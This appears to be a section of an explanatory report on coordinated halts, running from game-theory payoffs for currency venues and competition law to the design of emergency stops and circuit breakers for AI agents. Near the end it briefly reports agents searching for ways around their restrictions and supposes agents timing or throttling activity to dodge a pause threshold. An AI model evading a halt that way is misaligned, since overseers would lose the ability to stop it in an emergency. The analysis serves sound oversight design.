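Suppose two venues, A and B, trade the same currency and its price starts to collapse. Each has seconds to decide whether to halt or keep trading, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and combine fees, losses and customers' goodwill, with A's payoff listed first. T is a venue's payoff if it keeps trading while the other halts.

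| | B halts | B trades |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **A trades** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

A venue that trades alone can win the other's customers. If that makes T equal to 4, A does better by trading whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B halts, and 1 instead of 0 if B trades. B is in the same position, so both trade and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by halting. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt changes little, because each venue would still gain by breaking it.

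Trading alone in a panic can also lose money, since the venue or its dealers must handle every desperate seller. Suppose T is only 2. If B halts, A now does better by halting too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B trades, A still does better by trading. Both may halt or both may trade, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The amount of trust they need is easy to calculate. If A thinks B will halt with probability p, halting is worth 3p to A on average, and trading is worth 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Halting is better if p is above one half. For other values of T below 3, halting is better when:

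p > 1/(4 − T)

When T is 2.5, A must be at least two thirds sure of B. As T approaches 3, A must be almost certain.

T is probably lower for dealers than for platforms. A dealer who trades alone in a crash buys a falling currency with its own money, so its T is low, and most dealers in the franc market did stop serving clients. A platform collects fees while its users hold the positions, so its T is higher. This fits with EBS staying open that morning and with Reilly's remark that clients expect his platform to let them trade in all circumstances. Trust alone might therefore be enough to hold dealers to an agreement, but platforms would probably need a penalty.

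When T is 4, a fine of slightly more than 1 for trading during a halt would be enough to make halting the better choice, whatever the other venue did. FINRA's rules serve this purpose for US shares, but no authority can fine every currency platform.

Venues that expect to face later crises together have another reason to keep their word. If A trades during a halt, it gains 1 that day. But if B never trusts it again, A gets 1 instead of 3 in every later crisis. This is a weak deterrent in currencies, because the franc, sterling and yen crashes were years apart, and managers who broke an agreement during one crash might have left their jobs before the next.

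Trust is also harder to sustain among many venues. Take the extreme case where a halt is worthless unless everyone joins. If a venue relies on 30 others, each 90% likely to halt, the chance that all of them will is only 4%. For an even chance, each would have to be almost 98% likely to halt. A real halt could still work if a few small venues stayed open. It could also start with a futures exchange, since some dealers would stop quoting without its prices. The CME outage of 2025 suggests, however, that many others would keep quoting at wider spreads.

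### The obstacle of competition law

Banks and platforms compete with each other, so an agreement among them to stop trading may be illegal. The New York committee heard a reminder of competition law before it discussed AI, and the global committee heard one at the start of its June meeting.

The GFXC's *Competition/Antitrust Law Guidelines for Members of the Global Foreign Exchange Committee* (2018) show how little room antitrust law leaves for agreeing on a joint halt. Members may discuss shared problems, but no discussion may aim to encourage "uniform action", which includes a joint halt. Members may not discuss limiting their services or whether to deal with another company without prior review by the committee's secretariat. A member who hears such a conversation should leave.

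The guidelines also bar members from agreeing to avoid particular platforms, even ones that have not adopted the committee's own good practices, because that could be an unlawful boycott. Currency firms could thus agree on good practice, but they could not safely agree to enforce it against outsiders, even through the most obvious penalty of refusing to use a platform that had stayed open during a halt.

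Keeping the agreement informal would not exempt it from competition law. FMSB's *Competition Law Policy* (2025), from a standards body for wholesale markets, explains that the law covers any agreement, formal or informal, whose aim or effect is to restrict competition, and that it also covers sharing sensitive information without an objective reason.

These are cautious internal rules, and a court might accept a short halt that clearly protected the public, but platforms wouldn't want to test that during a crash. A government or regulator could remove much of the legal risk by ordering the halt itself or approving the plan beforehand, as the SEC does for US exchanges. For a global currency halt, authorities in many countries would have to do this. Alternatively, each platform could adopt its own pause and publish the rule. This is legally safer if each platform really decides alone, but the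 pauses might start at different prices and last for different lengths of time.

Rival AI companies would face the same question. If two of them agreed to cut off the same customer, they might be preventing an attack or excluding a competitor.

### The draft protocol for exchange outages

According to WatersTechnology's *Banks and HFTs team up to solve exchange outage dilemma*, European banks and trading firms began discussing a draft protocol to move trading to other venues when a main exchange crashes. This would be an agreement to keep trading, the reverse of a joint halt. Two trade associations, one for banks and one for principal trading firms, were arranging the talks, which were at an early stage.

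The article calls the difficulty a "first-mover disadvantage". If the main exchange for a share fails, a trading firm that starts quoting on a smaller one has no reliable public price to work from and may be the only firm there. Anyone with better information can then trade against it at a price that is bad for the firm. If ten firms start quoting together, they can learn from each other's prices and share the orders. Each firm would like to start if the others do, but none wants to go first.

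The firms' decision to move resembles the two-venue game when T is 2. Once firms trust each other to move, none gains by staying behind, so a "gentlemen's agreement" with no penalty could work. An agreement to halt would be less secure wherever it is very profitable to trade while others halt. The protocol should also be easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to halt, because it would give investors more places to trade.

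If the protocol works, it would make a deliberate halt harder. Firms practised in moving their business within minutes of an outage could do the same when one exchange halted trading on purpose. The protocol would need to distinguish an outage from a deliberate halt, and firms would have to refrain from moving their business during a halt.

### What a joint halt of AI agents would need

Suppose a faulty update causes purchasing agents in several countries to order the same medicine repeatedly. The agents run on many hosts' computers and use models from three companies. Wholesalers notice their stock disappearing and ask for a joint halt. The companies would need to have settled six things beforehand.

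**Trigger.** Someone has to decide that the trouble is serious enough. Suppose three bodies watch for it independently. Each has an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month. The choice of how many must agree makes a great difference:

| Who must agree | Real emergencies that lead to a halt | Chance of a false halt in a month |
|---|---|---|
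| Any one body | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree looks like a sensible compromise, since it avoids nearly all false halts while still catching about nine emergencies in ten. But if all three used the same AI model to watch for trouble, they might all make the same mistake, and a second body's agreement would be little extra evidence of an emergency.

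**Signal.** Everyone should receive the same message at the same time. BNB Chain had to contact its validators individually. The message should be in a form that recipients' systems can verify and act on, because a forged one could shut down a competitor or a hospital. It must also reach someone with authority to act. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public.

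**Scope.** The narrowest useful stop here would block new orders from agents with the faulty update. It should still allow them to cancel orders and finish payments they have started. A broader stop is easier to carry out but also affects agents that are working properly.

A halt could end automatically after two hours unless the same bodies renewed it. Companies would be more willing to join if they knew that a mistaken halt would be short. The limit should leave enough time to find the fault, which may take longer than the five minutes that US exchanges normally pause trading in a share.

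Some hosts will not reply to a halt request because they are asleep, suspicious or unwilling, so the plan should specify who acts next. For example, if a host has not confirmed the halt within five minutes, the model company could stop answering requests from the affected agents on that host, and payment companies could refuse those agents' orders.

In this respect, AI agents are easier to halt than currency markets. A currency halt across three venues works fully only if all three stop trading. If each is 90% likely to stop, the chance that all three do is 73%. A purchasing agent that needs a host, a hosted model and a payment company stops if any one of them cuts it off. If each is 90% likely to do so, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. These figures assume that each party decides independently and that the agent has no spare supplier or downloaded model.

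**Reopening.** Agents that had been placing 100 orders a minute could have up to 12,000 waiting after a two-hour halt. Releasing them all at once would repeat the emergency. CME cancelled many of the waiting orders before it reopened in November 2025, and hosts could do the same. They could then restart a few agents, check their orders for ten minutes, and restart the rest in stages.

### How much happens during a halt

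Counting the agents that stop gives too favourable a picture, because those that stop late have already done some of their work. Suppose 60% of agents stop after one minute, 25% after 30 minutes and 15% never. In the first hour:

| Share of agents | When they stop | Fraction of the hour they keep working | Intended actions that still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | After 1 minute | 1/60 | 1.0% |
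| 25% | After 30 minutes | 1/2 | 12.5% |
| 15% | Never | 1 | 15.0% |
| **Total** | | | **28.5%** |

The halt stopped 85% of the agents but prevented only 71.5% of the actions. In general:

share of actions that still happen = s₁·d₁/H + s₂·d₂/H + …

Each *s* is a group's share of the agents, each *d* is that group's delay, and H is the length of the period. A group that never stops has a delay of H.

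The formula is useful for deciding what to improve:

| Improvement | Actions that still happen in the first hour | In the first day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| The fastest group stops after one second | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| The slow group stops after 5 minutes instead of 30 | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| The refusers join and stop after 30 minutes | 21.0% | 0.9% |

Making the fastest companies faster achieves almost nothing. If most of the harm comes in the first hour, as with a cyberattack, speeding up the slow ones helps most. If the harm builds up over a day, persuading companies that refuse to halt matters far more, even if they respond slowly.

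The example assumes that all agents are equally active. If the agents that never stop are ten times as active as the rest, about 70% of the actions in the first hour still happen. Companies should therefore measure each group's share of actions, not its share of agents. This may be hard, because the hosts least likely to join are also the least likely to publish figures.

Work can also move to agents that are still running. If those agents performed a fifth of the actions the halt would otherwise have prevented, the total in the original example would rise from 28.5% to 42.8%. A partial halt of a currency market is weakened in the same way when orders move to another venue. Some actions also matter more than others, so a halt that stopped nearly every purchase could still fail if the one remaining agent was deleting a hospital's records.

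### Proposals for circuit breakers in agent markets

The best-known proposals come from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that very capable AI may first appear as a group of limited agents working together, so checking the safety of each agent separately would not be enough. It proposes that agents deal with each other inside controlled markets, or "sandbox economies", partly or wholly closed off from the ordinary economy. The safeguards it suggests for these markets include circuit breakers, records of what agents did, and ways to track their reputations.

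This design would avoid much of the difficulty of a joint halt. Whoever ran the market could pause every transaction in it, much as the exchange that lists a US share can pause trading in that share everywhere. The agents' hosts and model companies would not have to agree to each halt, because they would have accepted the rules when they joined.

However, the pause would stop only dealings inside the market. An agent that could also send emails, rent computers or buy from ordinary websites could keep doing so. To prevent this, the companies running those services would have to join the pause, or the market would have to control every connection to the outside. Tighter control would make the agents less useful to people who want them to book flights or order stock.

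Tomašev and colleagues recognise that current practice is far from this. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), they expected that, on current trends, an economy of AI agents would emerge spontaneously and be closely connected with the human one. If they are right, somebody would have to persuade businesses to move their agents into a more restricted market. A platform or bank could encourage this by accepting orders only from agents in such a market, but it might lose customers to a competitor that accepted any agent. This is the two-venue game again, and a high T would favour the competitor.

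A joint halt would also need a measurable trigger. A sudden rise in transactions, messages or failed payments could start a pause, but a popular sale could cause the same rise and set off a pause that wasn't needed. Mechner warned that traders rush as a trigger approaches, and agents that learned the threshold might also hurry to finish before the pause, or keep their activity just below the threshold. OpenAI's agents spent July 2026 looking for ways around their restrictions, so the designers of a circuit breaker should expect some agents to try to evade it.

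These two papers offer designs and arguments but report no trials of a circuit breaker. Blockchain validators have stopped whole networks together, which is good evidence that independent operators can coordinate a halt. However, those validators shared one system and stood to lose from the thefts. OpenAI's shutdown of its tests in July involved agents inside a single company. No published experiment appears to have tested whether rival AI companies would stop their agents in response to a shared signal.

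Such an experiment would not be difficult. Several hosts could run harmless agents that each record one action a minute. An organiser would send a halt signal at an unannounced time, perhaps on a Sunday night, measure how long each host took to respond, and enter the delays into the formula. Currency markets offer a precedent in Principle 33 of the Code, under which firms should rehearse their emergency plans with senior managers.

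A drill would reveal slow contacts, broken software and unclear authority, which probably cause much of the delay in the 30-minute group. It would be weaker evidence of whether companies would obey a real signal, because they lose almost nothing by halting harmless agents. In a real halt, a company with thousands of paying customers would have much more to lose, and the hosts that never intended to stop would presumably not volunteer for the drill.
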